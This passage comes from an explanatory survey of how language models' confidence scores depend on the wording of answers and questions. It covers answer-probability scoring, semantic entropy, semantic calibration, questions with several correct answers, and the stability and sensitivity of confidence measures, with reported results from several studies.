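The researchers also labelled the options with letters and scored only the letter. On MMLU, this met their condition on 78% to 100% of questions, depending on the model, compared with less than 4% when the prompt contained only the question. But OPT's accuracy fell further, to 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

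Listing the options didn't help the base models, which suggests that competition between wordings hadn't been hiding a great deal of knowledge. This evidence isn't conclusive, because listing the options also changes the task. A base model may be bad at using a list, which could cancel any benefit from reduced competition. An instruction-tuned model may gain because it can compare the options or because the prompt resembles its training data, which for FLAN-T5 included CommonsenseQA. But the experiment does show that probability on the options is a poor guide to accuracy. In a separate test on MMLU without worked examples, listing the options gave them 67% of the probability on average even when the question was missing. Adding the question raised their probability by only 3 percentage points on average but raised accuracy by 12.

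The mutual-information correction also had mixed results. It helped in nearly every test without listed options but usually hurt the strongest models when the prompt listed the options. With lettered options, it lowered text-davinci-003's accuracy on MMLU from 65.3% to 52.9%. For base models, Wiegreffe and colleagues recommended using the correction and leaving the options out of the prompt. For instruction-tuned models, they recommended lettered options and no correction.

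### Tests on newer models

These GPT-2 and GPT-3 results are old, but researchers still score base models by the probabilities of answer texts, especially during training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on 26 models with 2 billion parameters and three with 7 to 9 billion. One criterion was how far a benchmark score was above chance, relative to the score's random variation. By this criterion, PMI beat other scoring methods in 66% of comparisons on the small models but only 17% on the larger ones. This suggests that the PMI correction becomes less useful as models get larger, though the study included only three larger models and the criterion measures neither accuracy nor calibration.

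A more direct test comes from Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*. They had Claude write about five alternative wordings of every option and scored them all with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They then took either the best score for each option or the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. The sum is the closest practical approximation to the probability of a meaning. For comparison, they also reworded only the right option and left the wrong ones alone. The English models had these accuracies, in percent:

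| Test and model size | Original wording | Best wording, all options | Sum of wordings, all options | Best wording, right option only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, 1B | 72.3 | 70.5 | 71.2 | 79.9 |
| ARC-Challenge, 3B | 46.9 | 48.3 | 48.9 | 61.3 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 54.4 | 56.7 | 57.3 | 68.2 |
| HellaSwag, 8B | 54.6 | 51.6 | 51.5 | 60.5 |

Giving one option several chances to score well and the others only one will raise that option's score whether or not the model knows the answer, so the last column is not strong evidence that bad wording hides what models know. Once every option had the same chances, most of the gain disappeared or became a loss. On ARC-Easy, the best rewording raised the log probability of right options by 1.50 on average and that of wrong options by 1.79.

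The small changes in accuracy are the net result of many changes in individual answers. On ARC-Easy, taking the best wording corrected 102 of the English model's answers and made 149 correct ones wrong. In one corrected question, the right option, "parasite-host", had a probability of 0.015, while a wrong option, "mutualism", had 0.027. Rewording "parasite-host" as "parasitism" raised its probability to 0.61. In a question that the model then got wrong, shortening the wrong option "Genes are able to disappear and reappear in later generations" to "Genes can skip generations" raised its log probability from −30.3 to −12.7, above that of the right option.

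Summing the wordings' probabilities gave almost the same accuracy as taking the highest one, with differences below 0.7 points on these tests. This suggests that an even split, as between "sofa" and "couch", is less of a problem than a listed wording that is improbable, like "parasite-host". The gains on ARC-Challenge may also be slightly too high, because Claude first answered each question, and when its answer was right, the researchers added it to the wordings of the right option. This gave the right option a natural answer to the question that the wrong options lacked.

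The same researchers showed that wording can matter even when training content is nearly the same. They trained one 1-billion-parameter model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. On HellaSwag, the model trained on untranslated text scored 4.4 points higher with the original options, but 1.3 points lower with each option in its best wording. PMI reduced the gap between English and Spanish models on ARC-Easy only from 5.3 to 4.4 points, and it lowered the English model's accuracy from 71.6% to 61.2%.

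Larger models are still sensitive to wording. In four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, rewording only the right option raised accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Rewording all the options reduced the gaps between English and Spanish scores by 14% to 32%.

### The chosen answer and the confidence score

Competition among wordings seems to have only a modest net effect on which answer a model chooses. In Janeiro and colleagues' tests, summing over wordings raised or lowered accuracy by about 3 points at most. When a capable model chooses among lettered options, Wiegreffe and colleagues' condition rules out any effect on almost every question.

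The effect on a token score can be much larger, because a score can be far too low without changing which option ranks first. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees only which option ranks first. In an example from Wiegreffe and colleagues, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55, "puddle" has 0.35 and other strings have 0.10. "Whirlpool bath" wins however the remaining 0.10 is divided among synonyms, but the probability of its meaning could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65. The range can be far wider in open questions, where no list of options raises the probability of particular strings. "Parasite-host" and "parasitism" together had a probability of at least 0.62, about forty times that of the listed wording.

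These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show that the probability of a meaning would be better calibrated than the probability of a single wording. Adding the probabilities of other wordings could move an overconfident model's score further from its accuracy.

Competition also requires several wordings that could follow the same input. It probably explains little of the benefit from summing paraphrases in the 2020 experiment, where the prompt listed the options. Wiegreffe and colleagues note that a T5 model with UnifiedQA's training generated one of the listed options 99.4% of the time on OpenBookQA. Kim and Kang found that models state different confidence in two forms of a correct trivia answer. Competition cannot directly explain this difference, because each form was already in the input and the model only had to produce a number. It also cannot directly explain differences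 in P(True), where the competing outputs are "True" and "False" rather than two wordings of one answer.

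## The view that models are calibrated over meanings

Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings had little effect on which answers models chose, but it can change their confidence far more. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) argued that for most uses, only uncertainty about meaning matters. On this view, a model's probabilities can be a poor guide for individual strings but a good one once its sampled answers are grouped by meaning.

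### Semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues based their score, semantic entropy, on ordinary entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 if one outcome has all the probability and highest if all outcomes are equally likely. To compute semantic entropy, one samples several answers to a question, clusters those with the same meaning, sums the probabilities within each cluster, and takes the entropy over clusters instead of strings.

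Two answers go into the same cluster if each entails the other. "He was born in May 1950" entails "He was born in 1950", but not the reverse, so these go into different clusters. A smaller language model, trained to recognize entailment, classifies each pair. It is given the question along with each answer, since "Paris" on its own is not a claim. In a check against 300 hand-labelled answers, its classifications were right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a set of questions about supplied passages.

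Suppose a model answers the question about the rodeo hall of fame ten times:

| Sampled answer | Times | Share $p$ | $-p \ln p$ | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 | Idaho |
| It's Idaho | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | Idaho |
| The state of Idaho | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | Idaho |
| Wyoming | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 | Wyoming |
| Texas | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 | Texas |

The entropy over the five strings is 1.47. After clustering, Idaho has a probability of 0.7, Wyoming 0.2 and Texas 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. If the five strings had named five different states, the entropy would have been 1.47 before and after clustering, so entropy over strings doesn't distinguish the two cases.

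The example uses counts. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) does the same in its "discrete" variant, which is meant for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The standard version adds up the length-normalized probabilities of the sampled strings in each cluster, then rescales these sums to total 1. The two versions performed about equally well.

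Semantic entropy is computed for a question rather than for a single answer, and it can exceed 1, so it isn't a confidence score in the usual sense. It can still rank questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, so Kuhn and colleagues measured AUROC rather than calibration. They thought measuring calibration was impractical for open questions because it would require the total probability of every way of saying the right answer.

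With a 30-billion-parameter model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the clusters did nearly as well on TriviaQA (0.79), though not on CoQA (0.66). Out of ten samples per trivia question, the model gave an average of 1.89 distinct answers when it was right and 3.89 when it was wrong.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six chat and instruction-tuned models on five datasets, using sentence-length answers. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy over strings and 0.698 for P(True). Semantic entropy's advantage over string entropy supports the idea that variation in wording hides useful information about the model's uncertainty.

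The result depends on how the answers are clustered. In one case, a model said three times that the broadcaster BSkyB had launched its digital service in 1998, and two of those answers gave the exact day. The strict entailment rule put the answers into two clusters, which made the model look uncertain even though the exact day wouldn't matter to someone asking for the year. Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, because ten samples of the same popular misconception have an entropy of 0.

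### Semantic calibration

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, directly tested whether a model that gives one meaning in 70% of its samples is right 70% of the time, which a good AUROC doesn't establish. They estimated each meaning's probability from how often it came up among samples, so they didn't have to list every wording.

Their definition starts with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a question and an output and returns one of a finite set of classes. For the capital of France, it might map "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" to a single class. The probability of class $k$ for question $x$ is the total over all the strings $z$ in that class:

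$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B(x,z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

A model's semantic confidence is the probability of its most likely class. The model is semantically calibrated if this confidence is calibrated in the usual sense, with that class taken as the model's answer.

This definition guarantees that, with a perfect collapsing function, confidence doesn't depend on how the model phrases an answer. Whether that confidence matches accuracy is an open question, and there is no obvious reason it should, because training rewards a model for predicting tokens, not meanings.

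Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation based on the training loss, which for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose that on questions where a model has a semantic confidence of 0.7, its top meaning is right only 60% of the time. One could then scale down every string with the top meaning until they total 0.6, and scale up all other strings from 0.3 to 0.4. When the top meaning is right, the loss rises by $\ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.154$. When it is wrong, the loss falls by $\ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.288$. The average change is

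$$0.6 \times 0.154 - 0.4 \times 0.288 = -0.023$$

so the adjustment improves the model. It doesn't matter which wording the training text used, because the adjustment leaves the relative probabilities of wordings with the same meaning unchanged. The researchers prove the general version, that a model is perfectly calibrated over the classes of $B$ exactly when no adjustment of this type can lower its loss.

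They then assume that pretraining makes every easy improvement. The adjustment is easy only if the model can make it while writing one token at a time. To make "Paris" answers less likely, the model must change the probability of its first token, which might be "It" or "The". Before writing anything, it therefore needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up saying Paris, whether or not that answer is correct. The researchers prove that if the model has such an estimate at each step, it can make the adjustment with a small additional computation.

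The full argument is still a conjecture. The researchers have fully proved only the equivalence between calibration and loss, and have proved weaker claims for the other steps. The argument leads to three predictions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, should be semantically calibrated when they answer directly. Reinforcement learning and similar later training can destroy calibration, because they use a different objective. Chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, can also destroy calibration, because the model often can't predict its final answer before doing the reasoning.

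### Tests on base models, tuned models and chain-of-thought

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two sets of mathematics problems. Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 responses per question. Another language model extracted a short answer from every response to a factual question and from full-sentence responses to mathematics problems. For factual questions, it also judged which short answers were equivalent.

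Nearly all base models were well calibrated, whether they answered in a word or a sentence. Sentences vary much more in wording than short answers, so the similar results are good evidence that phrasing made little difference. Calibration didn't depend on model size either, and even models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were well calibrated. In earlier work on multiple-choice questions, larger models were usually better calibrated.

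Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To see which part of the tuning was responsible, the researchers compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one fine-tuned on example responses with the same kind of loss as in pretraining, and one trained further with direct preference optimization. The third was the worst calibrated. Direct preference optimization trains a model to favor the response people preferred in each pair, and there is no reason to expect that objective to produce calibration.

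Other comparisons of base and tuned models gave less uniform results. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports worse calibration after instruction tuning in every language it covers. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested models on classifying users' requests. Instruction tuning raised ECE in five of eight pairs of models and lowered it in three, roughly halving it for the Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. This second comparison used the probabilities of output strings rather than meanings, so it doesn't contradict the results for semantic calibration, but it is a reason not to assume that instruction tuning always worsens calibration.

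As predicted, chain-of-thought made models miscalibrated on mathematics problems, though base models were underconfident. On grade-school problems, their most common final answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. The same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself didn't cause the miscalibration.

The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how each model's answers would divide among meanings. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This evidence covers only 15 combinations of model and response style on one dataset. Most of the badly calibrated cases involved chain-of-thought, so some other effect of writing out the reasoning could produce the same pattern.

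Grouping answers by meaning isn't always enough to calibrate confidence. Lamb and colleagues had to fit a temperature before their grouped scores were well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and their theory applies only to questions like those in the training text. They would expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

### Rewording the question

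A collapsing function removes the effect of wording in a model's answers, but not in the question. If "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" lead to different answers, the model's confidence for one phrasing is weak evidence of its confidence on the underlying question. Some researchers use such disagreements to measure uncertainty.

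Yang, Chen and Pitas (2024), in *Just rephrase it!*, had a model rewrite each multiple-choice question ten times and used the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence. They compared four kinds of rewriting, from replacing words with synonyms to adding detail to the question. The model always gave its most likely answer, so any disagreement came from the rewriting and not from random sampling.

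They also offer an explanation of why this should work. Let $z$ be the log-odds of the model's best answer over the runner-up, for an average phrasing. Each rewriting adds some noise $\varepsilon$, and the model gives the best answer whenever $z + \varepsilon > 0$. If the noise follows a standard logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, this happens with probability

$$P(\varepsilon > -z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

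This equals the probability that the model itself assigns to the best answer over the runner-up. With $z = 1$, both are 73%. Rewording would then let a user recover a probability that the company running the model keeps hidden.

The match depends on how much the rewriting changes the question. With the same model and question, if milder rewriting produced noise half as wide, 88% of the answers would agree instead of 73%. Yang and colleagues found that the noise was often close to the assumed distribution, but a user can't easily check this for a closed model.

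Their improvements are large partly because the main baseline was weak. It assigned 100% confidence to every answer, which guarantees an AUROC of 0.5. A better comparison is with the model's own answer probabilities. These are the results for Mistral 7B on ARC-Challenge:

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 74.2% | 0.252 | 0.741 | 0.503 |
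| Agreement across expanded questions | 60.2% | 0.133 | 0.847 | 0.509 |

Rewriting improved calibration and discrimination, but it lowered accuracy by 14 points and made the Brier score slightly worse. (The Brier score here adds up the squared errors over all the options, so it can exceed 1.) The researchers suspect that some rewritings destroyed the meaning of the question. For example, one expansion of a question about where food first undergoes chemical change added "enzyme secretion". When the meaning changes, disagreement between the answers may reflect that change rather than the model's uncertainty about the original question.

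Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, studied how best to use a fixed number of samples on open questions. With GPT-3.5 and 12 samples per TriviaQA question, AUROC was 0.835 when all the samples came from one phrasing and 0.874 when three came from each of four phrasings. On Natural Questions, it rose from 0.692 with one phrasing to 0.720 with six. The researchers call this measure calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination.

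They turned each answer into a vector, so that similar answers were close together, and used the total variance of the vectors as the uncertainty score. The variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{total} = \text{average variance within a phrasing} + \text{variance between phrasings}$$

For example, in a simpler version with only two possible answers, "Idaho" counts as 1 and "Wyoming" as 0. Suppose a model answers "Idaho" 90% of the time to one phrasing and 50% to another. The variances within the phrasings are 0.09 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The phrasings' means are each 0.2 from the overall mean of 0.7, so the variance between phrasings is 0.04. The total variance is 0.21, about a fifth of which comes from the wording of the question.

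Cox and colleagues describe the part between phrasings as uncertainty about meaning and the part within a phrasing as uncertainty about token sequences. These names can mislead, because the part between phrasings mainly measures sensitivity to wording. It is large when the model treats questions with the same meaning differently. A model that split evenly between Idaho and Wyoming for every phrasing would have no variance between phrasings, even though it would be unsure of the state.

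In a comparison of two 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, rewording barely improved the base model's AUROC on TriviaQA, which was 0.875 with one phrasing and 0.881 with six. The chat model's rose from 0.792 to 0.836. This fits the finding that base models are already calibrated without rewording, and it suggests that later training can make confidence more dependent on how a question is worded. Phrasing still affected the base model, though. With two phrasings and six samples from each, 34% of its variance was between phrasings, compared with 38% for the chat model. The researchers expected sampling noise alone to produce a share of 17%.

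They also found that rewording didn't reduce accuracy, whereas it did in the 2024 experiment. But the baseline in their comparison used one randomly chosen paraphrase instead of the original question, so any harm from paraphrasing would have affected the baseline too.

### Questions with several correct answers

Semantic entropy and agreement among samples both treat disagreement among a model's samples as uncertainty. But when a question has several right answers, as in Lin and colleagues' arithmetic problems, they share the probability, so the samples can differ even when all of them are correct.

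Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give an example with two questions about headache drugs. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, a model says acetaminophen in 18 of 20 samples, so its confidence in that answer is 0.9. Asked for a drug sold without a prescription, it says acetaminophen 6 times and ibuprofen 12 times. It is again right in 18 of 20 samples, but its confidence in acetaminophen is only 0.3. If the two wrong samples agree with each other, semantic entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.90. Clustering can't fix this, because the two drugs are different answers.

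To measure the effect, the researchers built MACE, a benchmark of 12,000 questions in six areas, including awards, political offices and rivers. Equal numbers of questions have one, two, four and six correct answers. Many ask for one person who won a certain award between two years, so a wider range of years allows more answers while the type of knowledge stays the same. The researchers tested 15 confidence methods on models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT families. These are some of the results for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in percent:

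| Measure | 1 correct answer | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Confidence from semantic entropy | 60.8 | 57.9 | 49.7 | 45.2 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Verbalized confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |

Agreement among samples was within about 3 points of accuracy when a question had one correct answer, but 26 points below accuracy when it had six. P(True) and verbalized confidence fell much less, presumably because the model judges an answer it has already given and the other valid answers compete less directly. Neither rose, even though accuracy improved by almost 14 points, and both were far too high throughout.

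The problem was worse for larger models. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and by 5.6 for the 8-billion one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model can produce more of the correct answers and alternates among them. If so, measuring confidence by agreement underrates models that can produce more correct answers.

A semantically calibrated model can therefore misstate the chance that its answer is right. The argument from training loss compares the model's probabilities with the answers in its training text, where each text usually gives one answer. If people recommend ibuprofen twice as often as acetaminophen, a well-trained model should name the two drugs in the same proportion. It would then be calibrated as a predictor of which drug a given text names, but its confidence of 0.6 in ibuprofen would understate the chance that ibuprofen is a valid answer,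 which is close to 1.

Wang and colleagues propose semantic confidence aggregation (SCA), which adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers across clusters. In the headache example, acetaminophen's 0.3 and ibuprofen's 0.6 become 0.9. The method can leave out low-probability clusters, but this made almost no difference. On questions with one correct answer, SCA had an AUROC of 0.805, compared with 0.802 for agreement and 0.789 for semantic entropy. On a mix of questions with one, two, four and six correct answers, the AUROC fell to 0.767 for SCA, 0.753 for agreement and 0.725 for semantic entropy.

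SCA's gain over agreement is small, and because it adds up the probabilities of different answers, it can't distinguish two valid answers from two incompatible ones. If a model gives Idaho and Wyoming a probability of 0.45 each for the rodeo question, SCA reports 0.9, although at most one of them is right. SCA also still depends on wording, because the probabilities of a few long sentences may add up to very little. Wang and colleagues tested it on short factual answers, where this dependence on wording matters least.

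## The view that confidence hardly depends on the answer

Grouping sampled answers by meaning keeps wording from affecting confidence. But confidence can also stay the same under rewording because it barely depends on the answer. Such a score would be about the same for "Idaho" and "It's Idaho", as it should be, but also for "Wyoming". Xia and colleagues tested for this in a study posted in January 2026 and later revised. They concluded that most confidence scores are steady under rewording but change too little when the answer's meaning changes.

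### Stability, sensitivity and robustness

The study covered ten confidence scores, models from several families and four sets of short factual questions: SciQ, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from each model, and GPT-4o judged which answers were right and which meant the same. Two people checked 200 judgments and approved about 97% of GPT-4o's groupings. The researchers left out scores based on agreement among samples because their metrics already compare several samples, so their conclusion doesn't cover semantic entropy and similar methods.

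Let $c(y)$ be the confidence in answer $y$. For each question, let $G$ be the largest group of sampled answers with the same meaning and $S$ the smallest. Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence within the largest group:

$$\text{stability} = 1 - \text{SD}\{c(y) : y \in G\}$$

For sensitivity, let $D(A,B)$ be the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from $A$ and one from $B$. Then

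$$\text{sensitivity} = \bigl|D(G,S) - D(G,G)\bigr|$$

Both metrics are averages over all questions, and higher values are meant to be better.

Suppose a model gives four answers to the rodeo question, with these confidences:

| Answer | Confidence | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 0.8 | Largest |
| It's Idaho | 0.7 | Largest |
| The state of Idaho | 0.6 | Largest |
| Wyoming | 0.3 | Smallest |

The standard deviation of confidence within the Idaho group is 0.08, so stability is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. Confidence in the Idaho answers differs from confidence in "Wyoming" by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, an average of 0.40. Within the Idaho group, the average difference is 0.09, counting each answer's difference of 0 from itself. Sensitivity is therefore 0.40 − 0.09 = 0.31.

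Robustness measures how steady the model's confidence stays when the prompt changes rather than the answer. It is 1 minus the standard deviation of confidence across ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The researchers counted only the wordings that led the model to an equivalent answer.

### Why calibration can miss the problem

The simulated score based only on a question's difficulty did well on the older measures because of how Xia and colleagues set up the simulation. They drew each question's difficulty $d$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and made each answer right with probability $1-d$. The score was $1-d$ for every answer to a question, right or wrong, so it was calibrated by design.

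Its AUROC follows from the same setup. With $q = 1-d$, the density of right answers at $q$ is $2q$, and the share of wrong answers from harder questions is $2q - q^2$. The chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one is therefore

$$\int_0^1 2q\,(2q - q^2)\,dq = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83$$

which is the AUROC that the simulation found. The score's stability was 1 and its sensitivity 0.

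Another simulated score reported 1 with probability $1-d$ and 0 otherwise, drawn separately for each answer. It was related to correctness only through the question's difficulty, but its sensitivity was 0.18 because the metric takes absolute values and so counts random differences between groups. The score's low stability, 0.72, reveals this randomness, so each metric is hard to interpret without the other.

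### Results for real scores

The table shows averages over all the models for six of the ten scores.

| Score | Stability, SciQ | Sensitivity, SciQ | AUROC, SciQ | Stability, PopQA | Sensitivity, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| P(IK) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 |
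| Token score | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.20 | 0.84 |
| Token score, rescaled | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.84 |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

P(IK) has a sensitivity of 0 because its input doesn't include an answer. On PopQA, it closely resembled the simulated score based on difficulty, with an ECE of 0.08 and an AUROC of 0.82. It was far better on both measures than verbalized confidence, which had an ECE of 0.61.

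*CALIBER* (2026), which studies confidence before and after reasoning, distinguishes the chance that a model will solve a problem from the chance that the answer it has produced is right. P(IK) estimates the first, so it isn't defective for not depending on a particular answer. If a model answers "Idaho" 70% of the time and "Wyoming" 30% of the time, and only Idaho is right, its confidence should be 0.7 before it answers, but 0.7 is much too high once it has answered "Wyoming".

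Verbalized confidence is meant to be the second kind of estimate, but its sensitivity was only 0.05 on Natural Questions and 0.08 on TriviaQA. In a separate test of GPT-4o over all four datasets, sensitivity was 0.11. Larger models didn't consistently do better.

The near-perfect stability that Xia and colleagues found seems to conflict with Kim and Kang's gap of 0.114 between two accepted forms of a right answer. But Xia and colleagues compared answers sampled from a model, which probably resemble one another more than a dataset's alternative names do.

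Confidence changed more when the researchers varied how they asked for it than when they reworded the request for an answer. They tried seven requests for confidence, including scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 10, the word "certainty" in place of "probability", and a list of phrases such as "Highly Likely". Robustness to these changes was 0.913, compared with 0.986 for the reworded answer requests. The corresponding standard deviation of 0.087 is at least as large as the typical change in confidence between answers with different meanings.

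Scores that were more stable when an answer was reworded also tended to be less sensitive to changes in the answer itself. Across models and scores, the two metrics had an average Kendall correlation of −0.80, so in about nine out of ten comparisons, the result with higher stability had lower sensitivity.

Xia and colleagues suggest that scores are more sensitive when they draw on information from closer to the answer. P(IK) reads the model's internal state at the end of the question, whereas the classifier in the table reads it at the end of the answer. Drawing on information close to the answer can also make a score unstable. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model answered both "Concave lens" and "Concave" when asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The classifier gave the first answer a confidence of 0.07 and the second 1.00, perhaps because they end in different words.

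This explanation works less well for verbalized confidence. Both verbalized confidence and P(True) include the answer in the input, but P(True) was several times as sensitive. The model must either use the answer less when it states a number or lose the differences between answers when it converts them into a number.

### What confidence different answers deserve

The formal definition of sensitivity is too demanding. It requires confidence to differ by more than a set margin for every pair of answers with different meanings. If the rodeo hall of fame is in Idaho, a perfect judge should give both "Wyoming" and "Texas" a confidence of 0, which would not meet the definition. A perfect score reached a sensitivity of 1 in the simulation only because the researchers treated all wrong answers to a question as having the same meaning.

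On real questions, the perfect judge would have a sensitivity of 1 when exactly one of the two groups is right and 0 when both are wrong, so its average would be lower on a harder dataset. P(True)'s sensitivity of 0.25 on PopQA therefore doesn't mean that it achieved a quarter of what was possible.

The metric also doesn't measure whether the model is more confident in the right answer than in the wrong one. In the lens example, the model stated a confidence of 1.00 in "Convex", which is wrong, and 0.00 in both versions of "Concave", which is right. Verbalized confidence still had the best possible stability and sensitivity on this question, 1.00 for each.

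Another problem is that sensitivity depends on how widely the scores are spread. The rescaled token score in the table uses Platt scaling, which adjusts all of a model's token scores with the same two fitted numbers. Rescaling didn't change the AUROC, but it reduced sensitivity on SciQ from 0.17 to 0.04. Sensitivity fell because the scores moved closer together, not because they lost information about the answers.

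A more informative test would compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question and count how often the right one has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A score based only on the question's difficulty would get 0.5, the same as guessing. Moving all the scores closer together wouldn't change the result as long as their order stayed the same.

Xia and colleagues did part of this check. They separated the cases in which the two groups were both right or both wrong from those in which only one was right:

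| Score | Sensitivity, both right or both wrong | Sensitivity, one right and one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.084 | 0.089 |
| P(True) | 0.231 | 0.347 |
| Token score | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| Internal-state classifier | 0.170 | 0.270 |
| P(IK) | 0.000 | 0.000 |

P(True) changed more when the answers differed in correctness, which suggests that some of its sensitivity is useful. The token score changed by almost the same amount whether or not correctness differed.

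The faulty definition doesn't explain the low score for verbalized confidence. Sensitivity was only 0.089 even when one answer was right and the other wrong. Confidence differed by about 0.01 between answers with the same meaning, so on average a right answer can't have received more than about 0.1 more confidence than a wrong one, even if every difference favored the right answer.

The model's inability to identify the right answer doesn't justify such small differences either. If it answers "Idaho" in seven samples out of ten and "Texas" in one, and those frequencies are calibrated, the two answers should get confidences of 0.7 and 0.1, whether or not Idaho is right. Two wrong answers can therefore deserve different confidence, but only to the extent that the model has better grounds for one of them.

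Equal confidence in incompatible answers is also fine if the total doesn't exceed 100%, as when four mutually exclusive options each get 25%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) added up the confidence that models gave to the four options of multiple-choice questions. Average totals ranged from about 135% to 315%, depending on the scoring method and on whether the prompt presented the answer as the user's or the model's own. Totals this high show that the scores can't all be right, however much confidence should differ between answers.

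### Stated confidence when the answer changes or disappears

Models usually state confidence in round numbers, which could hide small differences between answers. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) avoided this problem by examining the probability of every possible rating, such as each digit from 0 to 9. They gave Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B different answers to the same question and compared the resulting distributions. The answers were up to 30 samples from the model for TriviaQA, and the four listed options for MMLU and for LogiQA, a set of logic questions.

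They measured the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $M = (P+Q)/2$ as the average of the two,

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{M_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with no outcomes in common. Most pairs of answers had values near 0, though some had much higher values. Seo and colleagues concluded that verbalized confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

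Their cutoff for "near zero", 0.1, is high enough to include differences that would matter to a user. Suppose a model gives a high rating with probability 0.9 for one answer and 0.6 for another, and otherwise gives a low rating. The divergence is 0.06, below the cutoff. But if the high rating stands for 0.9 and the low one for 0.1, expected confidence is 0.82 for the first answer and 0.58 for the second.

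The comparison also shares the sensitivity metric's weakness. Seo and colleagues chose answers that differed in content, regardless of which were right. With four options and one right answer, three of the six possible pairs contain two wrong answers, which may both deserve a low rating.

The same paper has stronger evidence against verbalized confidence. Its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.56 for Gemma, Llama and Mistral 7B on all three datasets, little better than guessing. Telling the models explicitly to consider their answer hardly helped. On TriviaQA, for example, it raised Gemma's AUROC only from 0.527 to 0.539.

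The researchers also replaced the answer with padding tokens, which carry no content, and asked for confidence as before. Llama on TriviaQA and Mistral on LogiQA still gave mostly high ratings. Padding is an unusual input, so this behavior may not be typical. But high ratings with no answer to assess are hard to explain unless the models strongly tend to give high ratings regardless of the answer.

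Seo and colleagues also traced attention through the models' layers and found that it was weaker from the confidence rating to the answer than from the rating to the question. This evidence is less direct, because a model could get the relevant information from one position in the answer and attend little to the rest. The researchers averaged over the whole answer, which would hide this.

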